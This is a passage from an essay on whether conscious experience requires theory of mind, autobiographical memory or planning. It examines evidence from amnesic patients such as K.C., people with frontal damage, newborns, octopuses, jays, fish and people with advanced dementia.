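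The usual objection is that a creature could have such a model and feel nothing. *An Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) of Consciousness* accepts much of Friston's framework but points out that it implies almost all living things have predictive models, while consciousness need not be so widespread. Friston's requirement of thickness only partly answers this objection. D.F., the patient who couldn't report the angle of a slot, turned her hand to fit it before the letter arrived. Her brain was apparently predicting the result of her movement without giving her any experience of the angle. Friston would have to say that this prediction was too brief or too simple to meet his requirement.

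He would then need to say how far ahead a model must reach. If half a second is enough, the requirement is close to Husserl's protention, and any patient who can describe a pain probably meets it. If the model must reach to next Christmas, many people with amnesia may fail it. *'Seeing the Dark'*, a related paper from the same year, treats consciousness as a matter of degree, so that a person is more conscious the further into the future they can explore possible actions. K.C. apparently could not do this for the next day.

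### "Blank, I guess"

In the interview he published in 1985, Tulving asked K.C. what he would be doing tomorrow. K.C. was silent for 15 seconds, then said he didn't know. When Tulving checked whether he remembered the question, K.C. repeated it correctly. Tulving asked him to describe his state of mind as he tried to think about tomorrow, and after another pause K.C. said, "Blank, I guess." He compared it to being told to find a chair in an empty room, and to "swimming in the middle of a lake" with nothing to hold you up.

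K.C.'s comparisons suggest that he was having an experience during the pause, since he noticed himself searching and finding nothing. His answer was also typical of him. In *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, Kwan (2015) asked people to imagine events that might happen to them in the next five years, using single words as prompts, and counted the details. K.C. scored below the 1st percentile. H.M. seems to have had a similar difficulty, although nobody published a formal test of it. When a researcher asked him in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial", according to *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*.

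### Scenes in pieces

K.C.'s brain damage was too widespread to show which part of the brain people need to imagine the future. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) studied five men with damage mainly to both hippocampi and ten healthy people. Each person imagined seven ordinary settings, such as a beach or a museum, and three events that might happen to them, such as something at Christmas. The researchers combined the amount of detail, the person's own ratings and a scorer's judgement into an overall score out of 60. The patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy people 45.1.

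The patients were as bad at imagining a beach as at imagining their next Christmas. *The Hippocampus*, a later review, points out that this counts against the idea that they had lost only the ability to travel mentally through time, because imagining a beach doesn't require thinking about the future. The patients tended to describe their scenes as collections of separate images. On a measure of how well the parts of a scene fitted together in space, they averaged 0.1 and the healthy people 3.7. Hassabis and his colleagues also gave one patient relevant pictures, sounds and smells, in case he just couldn't think of what to include, but he did no better. They concluded that the hippocampus provides the spatial setting that holds an imagined scene together.

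One of the five patients, P01, imagined scenes normally despite dense amnesia. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) reports the same of Jon, whose hippocampi had been damaged since he was a newborn. Scans showed activity in both men's remaining hippocampal tissue, which may explain their success. Researchers disagree about H.C., who has also had amnesia since childhood. A 2010 study found that she had difficulty imagining future events, but *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* reports the opposite in its title.

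In 2010, Larry Squire and his colleagues reported that their patients with hippocampal damage could imagine future events. They suggested that earlier patients had failed because of damage outside the hippocampus. Kwan replies with the case of B.L., whose known damage is confined to one part of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus. His descriptions of future events scored at about the 7th percentile. About one healthy person in fourteen would do no better, so his case doesn't settle the dispute.

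A different explanation is that people construct imagined events from details of remembered ones, so a patient with few memories has little to draw on. *Amnesia and Future Thinking* (Cole, Morrison and colleagues, 2015) describes a 66-year-old man, HCM, who kept some memories of his early life but had few from recent years. He could imagine fewer future events than healthy people of his age, and those he did imagine were out of date. This is what one would expect if he was using old memories to imagine the future.

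Whichever explanation is right, the patients in the 2007 study had experiences while they were imagining. On average, they rated their sense of being present in each scene at 3.5 out of 5, which was not significantly different from the healthy people's 3.7. The patients imagined less rich and more fragmented scenes than the healthy people did, but did not find them fainter.

### Choosing for a future one cannot picture

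K.C.'s blank answer led some researchers to describe people like him as trapped in the present. Craver and colleagues tested his understanding of time and how he made choices involving it.

In answer to the researchers' first questions, K.C. defined the future as events that haven't happened yet, and said that he could change it "by doing different things". Asked why a future event will not always be in the future, he answered, "Because time moves on." He could also put events from his own life in order. The researchers gave him 15 events from between 1960, when he was nine, and his accident in 1981, and he placed ten correctly on a timeline. Four of the five he misplaced were unknown to him, namely three accidents that had knocked him out and the time he permed his hair. The fifth was Expo 67, the world's fair in Montreal, and in placing it he apparently considered only the year in its name.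 But he placed the events too close together and too near the present, perhaps because he thought he was about ten years younger than he was.

Craver and colleagues gave K.C. a questionnaire about his attitudes to the past, present and future, because someone might answer questions about time correctly without caring about it, as a person blind from birth can use the word "red" correctly. He scored in the 1st percentile for living for present pleasure and only slightly higher for fatalism, the feeling that nothing he did would make a difference. He might have scored high on either if only the present had been real to him. His highest scores were for a positive view of his past and for concern with his future. His choices are better evidence than these self-reports, because someone can endorse saving for the future without ever doing it.

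Psychologists study such choices by measuring delay discounting, the way a reward loses value for someone the longer they have to wait for it. A common formula is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay, V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person now, and k measures how steeply they discount. Take $100 in a year's time, with D in months. If k is 0.1, the reward is worth 100 / (1 + 0.1 × 12) = 100 / 2.2, or about $45. This person would turn down $30 today and wait. If k is 0.5, the same reward is worth 100 / 7, or about $14, and the person would take the $30. If k is 0, the delay makes no difference, and the person would wait ten years for $100 rather than take $99 now.

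A man trapped in the present might care so little about later rewards that he always took the money now, or he might fail to register delays and always choose the larger sum. In the experiment, K.C. chose between an immediate sum and a later one of $100 or $2,000, with delays from a week to ten years. For each delay, the first immediate offer was half the later sum. A computer then raised or lowered the offer after each choice until it reached the amount that K.C. valued as much as the delayed sum. Kwan reports that, compared with 20 healthy people, K.C. was at the 50th percentile for willingness to wait for $100 and the 63rd for $2,000.

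The money was imaginary, but other studies have found that people discount real and imaginary sums in much the same way. When Kwan asked K.C. how he had decided, he said he had gone by a "gut feeling". When she pressed him about what he would do with the money, he supposed he would "put it in the bank". He had apparently made normal choices without picturing himself spending anything.

Kwan considered whether K.C. had been following a rigid rule, such as refusing any offer below a certain amount. Healthy people become more willing to wait if they first imagine something they expect to be doing when the money arrives. She repeated the experiment with reminders of personal events, and K.C. responded to them less than most people did, at the 5th percentile. Some of the other amnesic people she tested responded normally. Imagining the future may therefore help people be patient, but K.C. shows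 that they can give the future a normal weight without imagining it.

The last test concerned regret. K.C. could explain regret, and gave losing a lot of money as an example, but he couldn't think of anything he regretted himself. Craver and colleagues then used a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In a common version, you first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most people take the certain $1 million. You then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and most people choose the chance of $5 million. These preferences conflict, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million taken away from each.

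One explanation of the Allais paradox is that people expect to bitterly regret turning down a certain million if they end up with nothing. K.C. showed the usual pattern as much as healthy people did, and Craver and colleagues take this as some evidence that possible regret influenced him. This is their weakest result, because people may simply place a special value on certainty. Still, the contrast with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia is suggestive, because patients with that condition did not show the pattern (*Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox*).

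K.C. failed the Iowa Gambling Task, a test of decision-making in which people have to learn which packs of cards lose money in the long run. Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues (2016), in *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, found that he never came to prefer the better packs. But he was neither impulsive nor reckless on another gambling task, which did not require him to remember earlier results. He therefore probably failed the Iowa task because he did not learn from earlier results, not because he was indifferent to what would happen later.

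Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, accept that patients like K.C. can predict public events, such as the next big advance in medicine, but still hold that these patients have lost "temporal consciousness". The dispute is mostly about terminology, and neither side doubts that K.C. was conscious.

K.C.'s case is therefore good evidence that experience doesn't require episodic future thinking. It isn't evidence against Rolls's or Friston's theories, which would have to be tested in people who can't plan. K.C. could still weigh the results of his choices and play bridge, which requires thinking several steps ahead.

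### People who cannot plan

Planning depends heavily on the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. In 1928 the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield removed most of his sister's right frontal lobe because of a tumour. More than a year later, she invited him to a simple supper with her family and had all day to prepare it. When he arrived, the food was in the kitchen and one or two things were on the stove, but she hadn't made the salad or started the meat. She had looked forward to the evening, and was confused and upset after struggling with the meal alone, so she clearly still had feelings after losing much of her ability to plan.

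Intelligence tests can miss this kind of difficulty. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three people with frontal injuries who did well on such tests but whose daily lives were disorganised. The researchers sent them to a shopping street with a list of errands and a few simple rules. The three worked inefficiently, broke the rules and left errands undone. But they could still carry out individual errands, and Penfield's sister finished the supper with some help. All of them kept some ability to compare actions and their results, which may be all that Friston's theory requires.

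According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, patients with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex tend to choose the decks with large wins but even larger losses on the Iowa gambling task, as if reacting to the latest reward. People with hippocampal damage show no particular preference. Someone can thus be poor at acting for the future while remembering the past well, roughly the reverse of K.C.'s condition.

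### Akinetic mutism

A person with akinetic mutism lies awake and hardly moves or speaks, although they are not paralysed. The condition can follow damage to the inner surface of the frontal lobes, particularly the front of the cingulate cortex, or to deeper structures connected with it. The neurosurgeon Hugh Cairns and his colleagues introduced the name in 1941 to describe a 14-year-old girl with a cyst deep in her brain. Her eyes followed people around the room, and she would swallow food but not chew it. If someone kept pinching her, she slowly tried to remove the source of the pain, usually without tears or sound. When Cairns drained the cyst, she began to talk normally but remembered nothing of the time before, so her case leaves the same doubt as that of Damasio's patient L.

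In 1983, Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described another woman, who became mute and almost motionless after a stroke. She had largely recovered about a month later and could remember that period. She said she had been able to follow the conversations around her but hadn't replied because she had "nothing to say". She also said that her mind had been "empty", that nothing had "mattered", and that being unable to communicate hadn't upset her.

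When she described her mind as empty, she probably meant that she had no thoughts or wishes of her own, rather than no experiences at all. She had followed what people said, and someone who hears and understands a question without wanting to answer it is having an experience. Her account is a memory from a time of serious illness, so its details may be inaccurate. It is still better evidence than the girl's silence, because she is unlikely to have remembered following conversations if nothing had registered with her.

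Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described a milder condition in 1984. One of their patients had damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help start actions, after a severe reaction to a wasp sting. He could spend whole days doing nothing without getting bored, and he too described his mind as blank. Yet he scored normally on intelligence tests and readily did things when someone told him to. His mind seems to have been blank whenever nobody prompted him, whereas K.C.'s went blank only when he tried to think about his past or future.

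The neurologist C. Miller Fisher noticed something similar. Some patients who would not answer him at the bedside talked when he telephoned them. They had been able to speak all along, and people with akinetic mutism may likewise still be able to plan.

This limits what these patients can show. The woman who had nothing to say would be strong evidence against the claim that experience requires actually making or correcting a plan, since she apparently wasn't planning anything. But if experience requires only the capacity to plan, or only that sensations be available to a planning system, she may have met the requirement without planning anything. Friston could add that lying still is also an action, which her brain might have selected because it expected nothing better from the alternatives. That reply is hard to refute, but it weakens his theory, because very little that a conscious person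 did or failed to do would then count against it.

### Does frontal damage spare experience?

Rolls looks for his correcting thoughts partly in the prefrontal cortex, and many supporters of higher-order and global workspace theories also give it a central role. These views are hard to defend if people can lose that region and still have normal experiences.

Melanie Boly and her colleagues argued in 2017 that people can remain conscious after losing large parts of their frontal lobes. One of their examples was a New York stockbroker from whom a surgeon had removed large parts of both frontal lobes in 1930. He became boastful and childish, but when he toured a neurological institute with two neurologists, neither noticed anything unusual for more than an hour. Damage towards the back of the brain, by contrast, can take away a particular kind of experience, such as that of colour or movement.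 Boly and her colleagues concluded that experience depends mainly on the back of the cortex, and that the front is more involved in attending to experiences and reporting them.

The philosopher Benjamin Kozuch had used similar evidence against higher-order theories in 2014. He argued that if the prefrontal cortex produces the thoughts that make vision conscious, people with damage there should have striking gaps in what they see, but they don't.

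Matthias Michel and Jorge Morales replied in 2020 that the damage is almost never complete. Surgeons usually leave some prefrontal tissue, often on both sides, and the brain has time to reorganise. They also point out that cells in the prefrontal cortex tend to respond to many things at once. If so, losing some of them might make all experience slightly worse without removing any one part of it. Doctors could easily overlook such a change.

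Two studies provide some evidence of such subtle effects. In 2009 Antoine Del Cul and his colleagues briefly showed people a digit, followed by other symbols that made it hard to see. Patients with prefrontal damage needed a slightly longer gap between the digit and the symbols to report seeing the digit. In 2014 Stephen Fleming and his colleagues found that patients with damage at the very front of the brain judged faint images as accurately as other people but were worse at telling when they had been right. Kozuch replied in 2022 that higher-order theories predict different losses. He has a good case, since damage to a region that conscious vision depended on should do more than lengthen the gap a person needs by a few hundredths of a second or make them somewhat worse at judging their own answers.

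More recent studies give some support to each side. In 2021 Omri Raccah, Ned Block and Kieran Fox reviewed what happens when surgeons electrically stimulate the prefrontal cortex of awake patients. At most sites the patients reported no change in their experience, although stimulating the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate regions sometimes changed their emotions or made them smell things. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test on 256 participants that supporters of two rival theories, global workspace theory and integrated information theory, had designed together. Activity in the frontal cortex carried some information about what people were seeing, such as whether it was a face or an object, but little or none about other features, such as which way it was facing. When an image disappeared, the frontal cortex also didn't show the burst of activity that global workspace theory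 had predicted. But activity at the back of the brain didn't stay synchronised in the way integrated information theory had predicted.

Nobody has described a patient who lost the whole prefrontal cortex on both sides and could still describe their experience, so some small part of it might be necessary for experience. But people need not use that part for planning, since the same lobes also help control attention, speech and emotion. Penfield's sister could no longer organise a supper, yet she was upset when her guest arrived and it wasn't ready.

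## Infants, animals and the absence of all three capacities

Every patient described so far kept at least one of the three capacities. K.C. could not relive his past, but he could play bridge. Penfield's sister could not organise a supper, but she remembered inviting her brother to it. It is tempting to add such cases together:

1. Experience can exist without theory of mind.
2. Experience can exist without autobiographical memory.
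3. Experience can exist without planning.
4. So experience can exist without any of them.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if all three premises are true. A portable radio that can run on mains electricity, batteries or a solar panel keeps playing if it loses any one of them, but goes silent if it loses all three. Experience might likewise need at least one of the three capacities, but no particular one. Just as the radio plays as loudly on batteries as on the mains, someone who holds this view would expect K.C. to feel a pinprick as sharply as anyone else.

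In 2007 the neuroscientists Randy Buckner and Daniel Carroll suggested that people use a single ability, which they called self-projection, to remember the past, imagine the future and consider what someone else is thinking. Each involves shifting from the here and now to another point of view, and brain scans show activity in many of the same regions. Buckner and Carroll were not explaining experience, but someone who thinks experience requires these capacities could use their idea to argue that a creature feels something only if it can take up a point of view other than its present one. It is hard to see why a toothache should depend on that, but the only direct test is to study a being that lacks all three capacities.

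### Theory of mind in people with amnesia

If remembering one's own past and understanding other people depended on the same ability, a person who lost the first should have trouble with the second. Shayna Rosenbaum and her colleagues tested this in 2007 with two men, K.C. and M.L. A cycling accident had erased most of M.L.'s memories of his own life. The tests covered false beliefs, deception, sarcasm, empathy and reading expressions from people's eyes. According to York University, both men did as well as 14 healthy people on every measure. Rosenbaum suggests that they relied on general knowledge. For example, a person can know that a guest who spills wine will be embarrassed without remembering ever having spilled any.

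Endel Tulving, who worked on the study of K.C. and M.L., pointed out that they might have needed episodic memory to develop theory of mind in the first place. *Examining the Relationship Between Autobiographical Episodic Memory and Theory of Mind* (Rabin, 2014) reports that H.C., whose hippocampi were damaged soon after birth, performed as well as healthy people on a wide range of standard theory of mind tests. This is some evidence that K.C. and M.L. didn't need episodic memory to develop theory of mind.

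Those tests concern strangers and fictional characters, but in daily life people mostly have to understand their family and friends. In *Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory*, Rabin and colleagues showed H.C. and 18 other young women photographs of people they knew, taken at events they hadn't attended, and photographs of strangers. They asked the women to imagine what someone in each picture was thinking and feeling, then counted the details that went beyond what it showed. H.C. did about as well as the others with strangers, but she gave fewer such details about people she knew. About half of what she said about them described the photograph, compared with an eighth of what the other women said. She tended to make simple remarks such as "she looks really happy", while another woman suggested that the people in a picture "were probably afraid but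 they are trying to look cool".

When Rabin and colleagues repeated the test three years later, the difference in the number of details was smaller and could have been due to chance, though H.C. still relied more on what she could see. They had also told everyone not to use past experiences, and H.C. may have thought this meant she couldn't use facts she knew about her friends, even though those facts would have helped her. If the result is right, people use memories of shared events to work out how a friend feels, and someone without those memories understands the friend less fully. But H.C. clearly knew that her friends had feelings.

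K.C. lost his episodic memory but kept theory of mind, some knowledge of his life and concern for his future. Theory of mind can therefore survive the loss of episodic memory, though his case doesn't show whether the reverse is true. Because he still had at least one of the three capacities, his case can't refute the claim that experience needs at least one of them.

### A consciousness built in childhood

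A defender might also say that adults such as K.C. keep a consciousness that these capacities built when they were young. Cases of developmental amnesia can be used to test this claim for episodic memory. Besides H.C. and Jon, there is a German man with shrunken hippocampi. *Social cognition in a case of amnesia with neurodevelopmental mechanisms* (Staniloiu, Borsutzky and colleagues, 2013) describes him at 27. He was born seven weeks early and had trouble at school because of his memory, although his attention and short-term memory were good. He grasps the basics of what other people think and feel but has difficulty with complicated social judgements. His wallet contains a note telling him not to lend money, but he lends it anyway and seldom gets it back. A carer helps him to plan, manage his finances and remember appointments. He is a very good dancer, learns music easily and knows a great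 deal about luxury watches.

This man has had difficulties with memory, planning and social understanding since childhood. Nothing in the description suggests that he lacks subjective experience, and he is aware of his own memory problems. He has some ability in all three areas, though, so his case only approximates the absence of all three capacities. The same is true of H.C.

Staniloiu and colleagues note that the memory problems in developmental amnesia usually become obvious only at age five or six. This is likely because people don't expect younger children to remember much about events. If subjective experience required a well-developed autobiographical memory, healthy toddlers wouldn't have subjective experience either.

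### When children acquire the three capacities

Most children pass the standard false-belief task at about four, but they understand something about other people long before that. Bloom and German (2000) argue that psychologists should stop using the task to decide who has a theory of mind, partly because passing it also takes other abilities, such as following a story and resisting the urge to point to where the hidden object really is. Perner and Dienes (2002), in *Developmental aspects of consciousness*, cite evidence that infants of 13 to 15 months point at a distant object and check whether an adult is looking at it. Some researchers have reported that infants in their second year also keep track of false beliefs, although others have failed to repeat several of these results. Such infants might have only the simple kind of mind-tracking that Butterfill and Apperly (2013) describe in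 *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*.

Planning also begins early. By about 12 months, and perhaps by eight, infants can combine two familiar actions in a new way to get what they want, such as moving a barrier and then pulling a cloth to bring a toy within reach. Children learn to prepare for a later occasion at an older age. In a 2011 study by Thomas Suddendorf and colleagues, children saw a locked box. Fifteen minutes later, in another room, they chose one object to take back to it. Four-year-olds tended to choose the right key, but three-year-olds did not.

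Most adults' earliest memories date from when they were three or four. Psychologists call the lack of earlier memories infantile amnesia, and until recently many thought the infant hippocampus was too immature to store particular events. *Hippocampal encoding of memories in human infants* (2025) gives evidence that the infant hippocampus can store them. Tristan Yates and colleagues scanned 26 infants aged between four months and two years while they looked at pictures of faces, objects and scenes. About a minute after seeing a picture, each infant saw it again next to a new one. The researchers took longer looking at the old picture as a sign of recognition. The hippocampus had been more active when infants first saw the pictures they later seemed to recognise.

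The effect was reliable only in infants over a year old, and ScienceAlert's *Brain Scans Confirm Babies Form Memories, Challenging Long-Held Beliefs* reports that 11 of the 13 older infants showed it. Younger infants have a different kind of memory. Columbia University's *Why Don’t We Remember Being a Baby?* (2025) says that from three months the hippocampus helps them pick up patterns across many events. This is useful for learning a language but doesn't preserve any one event.

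Yates suggests in *Episodic-like memory in infancy* (International Congress of Infant Studies) that the brain does form early memories, and that they disappear because of how it stores or retrieves them. Experiments on mice support this. When researchers used light to reactivate the cells that had been active while a young mouse learned something, the mouse, by then an adult, behaved as if it remembered. So being unable to recall your first birthday is not evidence that you experienced nothing that day, just as the surgical patients' failure to recall pain was not evidence that they had felt none.

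The study makes a one-year-old a poor example of a being with no memory for events, even though recognising a picture after a minute is much less than remembering one's own life, so we need a younger example. Even at two or three months, infants who have learned to kick to make a mobile move will kick again when they see it a week later, though researchers disagree about whether they remember the earlier occasion or have just learned a habit. A baby in its first week shows no sign of remembering particular events, planning or attributing thoughts to anyone. Newborns have learned to prefer their mother's voice to a stranger's, but they could have learned this simply by hearing her often in the womb.

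### Whether newborns have experiences

Until the 1980s, many doctors believed that newborns could not feel pain, and surgeons operated on some of them without anaesthetic. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, evidence from babies' behaviour and brains has since convinced many experts that they do. In 2015 Sezgi Goksan and colleagues lightly poked the feet of ten newborns and ten adults in a brain scanner. Eighteen of the 20 brain regions that became active in the adults also became active in the newborns.

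This overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in 2016 Tim Salomons and colleagues found the usual pattern of activity in two people who had never been able to feel pain because of a rare genetic condition. The regions evidently respond to more than pain, perhaps to anything sudden and important. After a heel prick, a newborn also cries, grimaces and has a faster heartbeat, and sugar water or being held calms it. Each of these responses could be automatic, but together they closely resemble an older child's response to being hurt.

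Passos-Ferreira, in *Can We Detect Consciousness in Newborn Infants?*, considers signs of awareness that researchers first identified in adults. In one experiment, people hear groups of five tones, usually four identical ones followed by a different one. Occasionally all five are identical, which is surprising only to a listener who has kept track of the earlier groups. Adults show a characteristic late brain response to this surprise when they are awake and attentive, but not when they are asleep or distracted. Researchers have found similar responses in three-month-olds and in awake newborns in their first week.

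Athina Tzovara and colleagues reported in 2015 that some comatose patients' brains detected such surprises, which contradicts Passos-Ferreira's claim that nobody has observed the brain doing so unconsciously. Other researchers disputed the team's interpretation. If Tzovara and colleagues were right, the newborns' responses are much weaker evidence of experience, and would show only that a newborn's brain can compare current sounds with those it heard a few seconds earlier.

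Vision experiments give mixed evidence on whether infants have the same limits on awareness as adults. An adult who has just noticed one picture often misses another that follows within half a second. Five-month-olds show a similar effect that lasts more than twice as long, so they may have the same limit, only slower. But when an object appears briefly among four dots and the dots stay on the screen after it has gone, adults don't see the object, while infants under seven months apparently do.

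A common explanation is that the dots interfere with signals returning from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones. If young infants lack those signals, the dots have nothing to disrupt. Some theorists think conscious vision depends on these signals, in which case the infants might see nothing consciously. Passos-Ferreira suggests that infants may have some returning signals, enough for conscious vision, without the later ones that the dots disrupt. The experiment concerns only vision, and a baby who saw nothing consciously could still feel hungry.

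Perner and Dienes date awareness much later, to between 12 and 15 months. They look for things adults can't do without being aware of what they are doing, such as using words to refer to objects, and ask when children start doing them. They also note that infants of about 14 months will copy an odd action they saw the day before, such as touching a box with the forehead to light it up. Amnesic adults who see such actions don't copy them a day later, which suggests the infants really remember.

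Even so, this evidence can show only that children are aware by that age, not that they were unaware earlier. To argue that younger infants are unaware, Perner and Dienes need their other assumption, that awareness requires some understanding of one's own mental states. That assumption is the higher-order view, so the age at which they say awareness begins can't be evidence for it.

The philosopher Dan Zahavi uses infants to argue in the opposite direction. In *The embodied self-awareness of the infant* (2004), he asks whether they refute the idea that self-awareness depends on a theory of mind. In a 1997 experiment by Philippe Rochat and Susan Hespos, newborns turned more often towards an experimenter's finger touching their cheek than towards their own. They could do this without thinking about themselves, so the result is only modest evidence for a minimal self. But if a newborn does have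 a minimal self, it did not come from understanding other minds.

Most people who study the subject think newborns are conscious. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) asked people at two conferences whether newborns are conscious. Of the 247 who answered, 75 per cent said yes, 9 per cent said no, and the rest were undecided. While 87 per cent thought newborns have sensations and emotions, only 24 per cent thought they have conscious thoughts. Just under half thought self-consciousness begins after six months. The survey adds little evidence, because only about a fifth of the people registered for the conferences took part and their opinions rest on the same experiments. It does show that many experts accept that experience can come before theory of mind, autobiographical memory and planning.

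Someone who thinks experience requires memory and planning could still attribute it to healthy newborns, because their brains are already developing the systems that will later support both. Children with hydranencephaly are a harder case for this view. Fluid replaces most of their cerebral cortex before birth, and they never learn to speak. In 2007 the neuroscientist Björn Merker described a week he had spent with five of these children and their families. The children smiled and laughed when enjoying themselves, fussed and arched their backs when they were not, and preferred particular people and tunes. Many such children keep some cortex, and sceptics can call the smiles reflexes. But if the children do have the feelings that their families see in them, they have them without any realistic prospect of developing autobiographical memory or the ability to plan.

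### Octopuses, jays and fish

Most octopus species live alone, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so the young have no parent to learn from. Octopuses and humans last shared an ancestor, probably a small worm-like animal, more than 500 million years ago. If octopuses feel pain, experience probably did not evolve only in lineages whose members kept track of one another's minds.

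Robyn Crook published an experiment on octopus pain in 2021. She let octopuses explore a tank with differently patterned chambers, then injected dilute acid into one arm and kept them in the chamber they had preferred. Afterwards they avoided it. Octopuses with acid in their arms came to prefer a different chamber where she gave them a local anaesthetic, but octopuses without the acid did not. The octopuses given acid also picked at the injected spot with their beaks, and the anaesthetic stopped the nerve signals travelling from the arm towards the brain.

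A reflex could make an octopus pull its arm away, but it would not make the animal later avoid a place or seek out one where it had found relief. Rolls thinks animals do much of their learning without feeling anything, and he could say that an octopus might learn all this in the same way. Carruthers once denied that most animals have experiences, but he relied on a theory he has since given up. We would expect Crook's results if the acid hurt, and no one has a comparably simple explanation on which it didn't.

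Octopuses probably don't lack all three capacities. Biologists have filmed octopuses off Indonesia carrying coconut shells across the sea floor to hide in later, which looks like planning. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, report that cuttlefish, close relatives of octopuses, can remember whether they saw or smelled a piece of food. Octopuses are a fairly good example of animals with little or no theory of mind, although some live near one another or hunt alongside fish.

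Western scrub jays are even less suitable, because they may have all three capacities. Davies and Clayton describe experiments in which jays hid insect larvae, which soon rot, and nuts, which keep. The jays later looked for the larvae only if the larvae would still be fresh, so the birds remembered what they had hidden, where and how long ago. Davies and Clayton call this "episodic-like" memory because there is no accepted way to tell, without language, whether an animal relives an event.

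In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues kept jays overnight and let them into one of two rooms each morning. Only one room ever had breakfast in it. When the jays unexpectedly got nuts to hide in the evening, they hid more in the room without breakfast. They may have been planning for the next morning, or they may have tended to hide food wherever they had been hungry. Piero Amodio and colleagues tested both explanations on Eurasian jays in 2021 and found support for neither, since the birds spread their food evenly. Scrub jays also move food that another bird has watched them hide, particularly if they have stolen food themselves. The experiments make it less likely that these abilities are uniquely human, but they can't show what a creature without them would feel.

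Simpler animals are more likely to lack all three. In an experiment by Lynne Sneddon, zebrafish normally preferred a tank with plants and gravel to a bare one. After she injected them with acid, they moved to the bare tank if its water contained a painkiller. In Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers's survey, 74 per cent of respondents thought that at least some fish are conscious.

Even fish may have a form of event memory, however, and one theory makes it essential to their experience. Zacks and Jablonka (2023), in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, attribute a minimal form of consciousness to all vertebrates, which they think requires a way of storing events but not metacognition. They propose that in early fish the counterpart of the hippocampus both recorded events and made information available across the brain. In mammals the cortex could have taken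 over the second function, which would explain why people with hippocampal damage remain conscious. If they are right, a fish that lost its event memory might lose all experience, although a person would not.

The event memory they have in mind falls far short of autobiographical memory, and their proposal about fish brains is still speculative, but it illustrates why animals can't easily settle the question. The simpler an animal is, the surer we can be that it lacks all three capacities, but the harder it is to show that it feels anything. A sea slug, for example, has no autobiographical memory or theory of mind. It pulls in its gill when touched and learns to do so more strongly after a shock, but the circuits involved are so simple that few people would confidently call the shock painful.

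### Advanced dementia

An adult in the last stage of Alzheimer's disease may come closer than any animal to lacking all three capacities. She may say only a few words, fail to recognise her children, and be unable to dress or feed herself. If she has forgotten the facts of her life as well as its events, she has lost even the little autobiographical memory that Clive Wearing kept. She can't answer questions about what other people believe, and she doesn't appear to plan anything.

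Such patients can't be relied on to say when they are in pain, so nurses watch the patients' breathing, faces, sounds and movements, and note whether anything comforts them. In 2011 Bettina Husebø and colleagues tested whether pain explained some of the agitation common in dementia. They studied 352 people with moderate or severe dementia in Norwegian nursing homes. Some received regular treatment for pain, usually just paracetamol, and the others had their usual care. After eight weeks, agitation had fallen by 17 per cent in the treated group, significantly more than in the group given usual care. Paracetamol is not a sedative, so some of these people had probably been agitated because they were in pain.

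The trial's participants with moderate dementia had certainly not lost all three capacities. Even in the last stage, it is hard to tell whether a patient has lost a capacity or can no longer show it. Someone who can't speak or follow instructions will fail any test of false belief. Relatives and nurses also report that people who have not spoken sensibly for months occasionally recognise their family and talk about old times, often shortly before they die. Researchers call this paradoxical lucidity. Most of the reports are recollections, but if they are accurate, some of what the disease seemed to have destroyed must have survived.

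Patients with dementia had all three capacities for most of their lives, so evidence from them can't answer the objection that experience needs these capacities in order to develop. Evidence from newborns is useful here because they have not yet had the capacities. But newborns' brains are immature in many ways, so it helps to also have evidence from patients, whose adult brains once supported experiences they could describe.

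### Evidence without words

K.C. said that he could feel a pin, explained what he meant and answered further questions. A newborn, an octopus and a patient who no longer speaks can't describe what they feel, so we have to infer their experiences from signs such as crying, avoidance and brain activity. Researchers came to trust those signs by studying adults who could say what they felt, and who also had theory of mind, autobiographical memory and the ability to plan. Someone who thinks experience requires at least one of these capacities can therefore say that the signs accompany experience only in beings that have one. Another experiment looking for such signs in newborns would not refute this, because the same reply would apply to its result.

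K.C. is a clear counterexample to the claim that experience requires episodic memory. There is no equally clear case of experience without all three capacities, so it is only probable that experience can occur without any of them. That conclusion rests on the idea that similar behaviour, nerves and relief from painkillers have a similar cause, which is more convincing for a human being than for an octopus. This reasoning also gives little evidence of what such experiences are like. A newborn's pain might be as intense as an adult's or much duller, and nobody knows how to compare them.

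Dementia gives a reason to think the probability is high, because it takes these capacities away gradually. A woman with an arthritic hip who develops Alzheimer's disease might at first complain about the hip in full sentences, a few years later say "sore" when a nurse turns her over, and eventually only grimace and clutch at the sheet. Her hip would be no better, and paracetamol would still settle her. Anyone who thinks experience needs at least one of the three capacities would have to say that turning her over stopped hurting when she lost the last of them.

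## What a minimal criterion of consciousness should contain

A criterion of consciousness states what consciousness requires, while a marker is evidence of it. A nurse who gives paracetamol to a woman with advanced dementia after seeing her clutch at the sheet is using the clutching as a marker. Confusing markers with criteria does most harm to beings that can't speak, because anyone who treats a marker as a requirement will conclude that a being without it feels nothing.

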